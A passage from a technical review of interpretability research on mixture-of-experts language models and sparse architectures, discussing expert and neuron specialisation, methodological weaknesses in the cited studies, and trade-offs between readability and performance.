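In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six MoEs with six dense models on 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX subscripts, loops in code and tokens that contain a digit. For each concept and each expert (or dense MLP), they found the k neurons whose average activations differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a classifier to detect the concept from those neurons. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, that neuron probably represents mainly that concept.

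The experts often came close to their best F1 score with a single neuron (k = 1), while the dense models needed more. The gap was largest at k = 1 and wider for models with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of its eight experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same number of total parameters and seven times as many active ones, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

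However, the procedure may favour the experts in two ways. First, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They began with equal numbers of tokens with and without each concept, but the router can send an expert more of one kind than the other. A classifier that labels every token as having the concept gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the tokens have it and 0.95 when 90% do. An expert that receives mostly verbs could therefore score well on verbs even if none of its neurons distinguished verbs from other tokens. The expert would still be specialised in a sense, but only because of which tokens the router sent to it.

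Second, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result for each concept from any MLP or expert in the model. OLMo-7B has 32 MLPs to choose from, Mixtral has 256 experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. An average Qwen3 expert would receive only about 310 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept, which leaves about 80 for testing, so some experts will score well by luck. They describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best expert.

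Both problems grow with the number of experts, so they could be part of the reason neurons look cleaner when routing is sparser. Choosing the expert on separate data and counting unrouted tokens as zero activation would give a fairer comparison. The toy models make a real effect plausible, but its size in language models is still uncertain.

### Whole experts as units

Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a single unit. They measured its activity on a token by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, because a selected expert can still contribute almost nothing. For every expert in 14 layers of three models, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected the 40 passages where it was most active. A language model wrote a one-sentence description from 20 of these passages and the words the expert promoted in them. A second model used the description to tell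 ten of the remaining passages from ten that activated other experts.

Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, and many of those for Qwen3-30B-A3B exceeded 0.9. Always answering yes would give 0.67. The experts seemed to perform narrow tasks rather than cover whole subjects. One in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

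These scores cover only the peaks of an expert's activity. An average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight, or about 250,000 of the 2 million, but its description comes from the 40 passages where it is most active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are also much easier to describe at their strongest activations than over their full range. A low score, however, can result from an inaccurate description. One expert labeled "achievement and overcoming verbs" had an F1 of 0.18, but it also responds to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

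Herbst and colleagues tested whether the descriptions predict an expert's effects. They chose 30 OLMoE experts and wrote 20 new prompts for each. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should be active on the second "the" and promote "room". They then estimated how much each expert in the layer added to the score of the word the chosen expert should promote. In most cases the chosen expert was the largest contributor or at least among the top eight.

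Only eight experts run at a time, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the chosen expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a random choice of eight from 64. The test is therefore good evidence that a description predicts when an expert runs, but weaker evidence about what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues estimated contributions in this test without switching the experts off.

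#### Several kinds of work in one expert

The main counter-evidence is Zhou, Zheng and colleagues' *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026). They ranked the neurons of six MoEs by the size of their contributions on different kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected for random sets.

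Many of these neurons are in the same few experts, so the overlap could just reflect which experts the router prefers for each domain. Zhou and colleagues checked this by calculating the overlap expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The real overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the samples shared particular neurons within the experts, not only the experts themselves.

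A single expert usually contains neurons important for several domains. Experts with an unusually large share of one domain's neurons tend to receive more of that domain's text, but the correlation is moderate, with medians between 0.37 and 0.67 in the six models. A description of the whole expert could therefore miss that it uses one group of neurons on medical text and another on code.

This objection is weaker against experts in narrow tasks than against experts in broad subjects. An expert that closes brackets could be used for both mathematics and code, with somewhat different neurons active for each. Some of the apparent specialisation by domain may also reflect format rather than subject, since multiple-choice questions and free-form text in the same category shared only 35% of their top neurons on average.

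Experts can also look stable while the neurons inside them change. Between neighbouring checkpoints in OLMoE's pretraining, the median correlation of importance rankings was 0.990 for experts and 0.939 for neurons. Over all of pretraining, the correlation for neurons fell to 0.337.

Zhou and colleagues used their rankings to remove neurons from the models, which gives some indication of whether neurons or whole experts matter more in practice. With a quarter of the neurons removed, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 71.9 points over 11 tasks, compared with 69.0 for a method that removes whole experts. When they removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, the whole-expert method scored 60.8 points and the better of their two methods scored 52.7, so neither unit is clearly the right one for every model.

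### Experts designed to be readable

Some researchers change the MoE itself to make it easier to interpret. Monet (Park et al., 2025) builds a form of sparse dictionary learning, the idea behind SAEs, into pretraining and uses a very large number of experts, so that switching experts on or off can edit the model's capabilities. MoE-X (Yang et al., 2025) uses wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that takes their sparsity into account. According to Schug, earlier interpretable architectures typically reduced performance or were hard to scale, which limited their adoption.

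In the Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) of Mankash and colleagues, each expert reads the whole input but writes to its own part of the output. In a standard MoE, every expert adds a full-width vector to the residual stream, so the contributions of different experts overlap. The final MoWE models have 768 experts per layer, one for each output coordinate, and run 38 of them on each token. Each expert has eight hidden units.

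By the definitions used for transcoders, MoWE has neuron-level sparsity, because each expert adds a multiple of one fixed vector, the axis of its coordinate. This holds even though a small nonlinear network computes that multiple.

To measure how readable the coordinates are, Mankash and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the passages that activated it most, then rate from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted new passages. They called this rating r. They also rated the fit of a description borrowed from another coordinate, q, and calculated

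specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

A vague description that fits everything therefore scores close to zero. The control was the same test run after a random rotation of the output, which keeps all the information but changes the axes.

| Model | Parameters | Multiplications per token | Cross-entropy (nats) | Specificity | Specificity after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
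| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

The standard MoE predicted text best, but its output coordinates were no more readable than random directions. Sparse routing alone therefore won't make every part of a model readable. This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who studied different parts of the model: the neurons inside experts and the experts themselves.

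An SAE with 38 active features, trained on the dense model's MLP outputs, had a specificity of 0.489. The MoWE model's coordinates were about as readable as these features and had no splice cost, and the model's cross-entropy was 0.035 nats lower than the dense model's. However, Mankash and colleagues tested readability on only one trained model of each kind.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. To match the MoWE's compute, the dense model has only 455 neurons per MLP for a residual stream of width 768, whereas GPT-2 has 3,072. A dense model with fewer layers and wider MLPs might have done better. The MoWE's loss was 0.197 nats higher than the standard MoE's, which raises perplexity by 22%. That is a large increase, although it is the total for all 19 layers and the standard MoE had a third more parameters.

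The two MoEs also differed in the size of their units. They had the same number of experts, the same number active and the same hidden width, but a standard expert could write in up to eight learned directions, while a MoWE expert could write along only one fixed axis. The standard MoE, with the larger units, had the lower loss. MoWE's higher loss may come from having only 768 directions per layer, which training can't choose, rather than from using single vectors as units.

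### Experts with a single neuron

Schug removed that restriction while keeping the units as small as possible. In his sparsely gated linear neurons, each expert is one neuron with no nonlinear function of its own. The layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ, summed over the selected neurons

where vᵢ is the neuron's input vector and uᵢ its output vector, both learned. A separate gating network computes the weights gᵢ and keeps the largest. The layer has 16 parallel groups of neurons and selects eight from each, so 128 neurons are active on a token. In the largest models, this is less than 0.1% of the parameters in these layers.

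Once the gate's selection is fixed, the layer is a linear map of rank at most 128. Each neuron has the form of a rank-one MOLT transform and always writes along one fixed vector. If restricting each neuron to a single output vector were incompatible with good language modelling, replacing every MLP with such a layer should have made performance considerably worse.

Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with sparse expert layers. He compared them with a standard MoE with 16 experts, PEER (an earlier design with one-neuron experts), and two kinds of dense layer. At equal compute, his models had competitive perplexity at all four budgets, and he describes the overall result as an improvement.

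Adding a nonlinear function to the neurons made the models worse. At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity of 18.19 with linear neurons and between 20.64 and 21.09 with three common nonlinear functions, an increase in loss of at least 0.126 nats. Selecting neurons apparently provides all the nonlinearity the layer needs.

These results are strong evidence against the general claim that only large units preserve performance. They extend the finding from Korznikov and colleagues' story model to much larger models and ordinary web text. Like that finding, they don't show whether a few single vectors can imitate an MLP trained without sparsity, which is the task Oldfield and colleagues' complaint is about.

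The comparison also matches compute but not memory. The number of operations is a poor guide to training time because current hardware is much better at dense calculations than sparse ones, and Schug acknowledges that his results may not carry over to actual running times.

There is much less evidence that people can understand these neurons. Schug studied a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. He used the gate weights on each token to identify the circuit in use, then looked for other tokens with similar weights. The circuit for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and that for the name "Max" resembled those for other names, but the closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to it.

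He also took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was", where the stories strongly suggest the next word, and ran one prompt with the gate weights from the other. This moved the prediction only moderately towards the other prompt's answer. The experiments show that the gate's choices are meaningful and affect the output, but not what share of the neurons a person could describe.

### Sparse weights

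Training a model to be sparse from the start can also make it inefficient, as OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers show. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues limited both the connections between units and the number of active units. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, and about a quarter of the activations were nonzero.

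The researchers trained these models on Python code and measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it alone. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model. The circuit for quotation marks needed nine connections, and they could explain every one.

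When Gao and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters instead of the loss, making the weights sparser reduced circuit size but raised the pretraining loss. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

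An MoE saves compute because it can skip a whole expert. The clearest circuits came from a quite different kind of sparsity, with zeros scattered among the weights. Scattered zeros are much harder for hardware to skip, and Gao and colleagues kept the gradients dense in training, so a model with this kind of sparsity needs far more compute than its number of nonzero weights suggests.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a weight-sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate one model's activations into the other's before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. The results are preliminary, and the method has the same problem as other sparse autoencoders, because the explanation is only as accurate as the translation.
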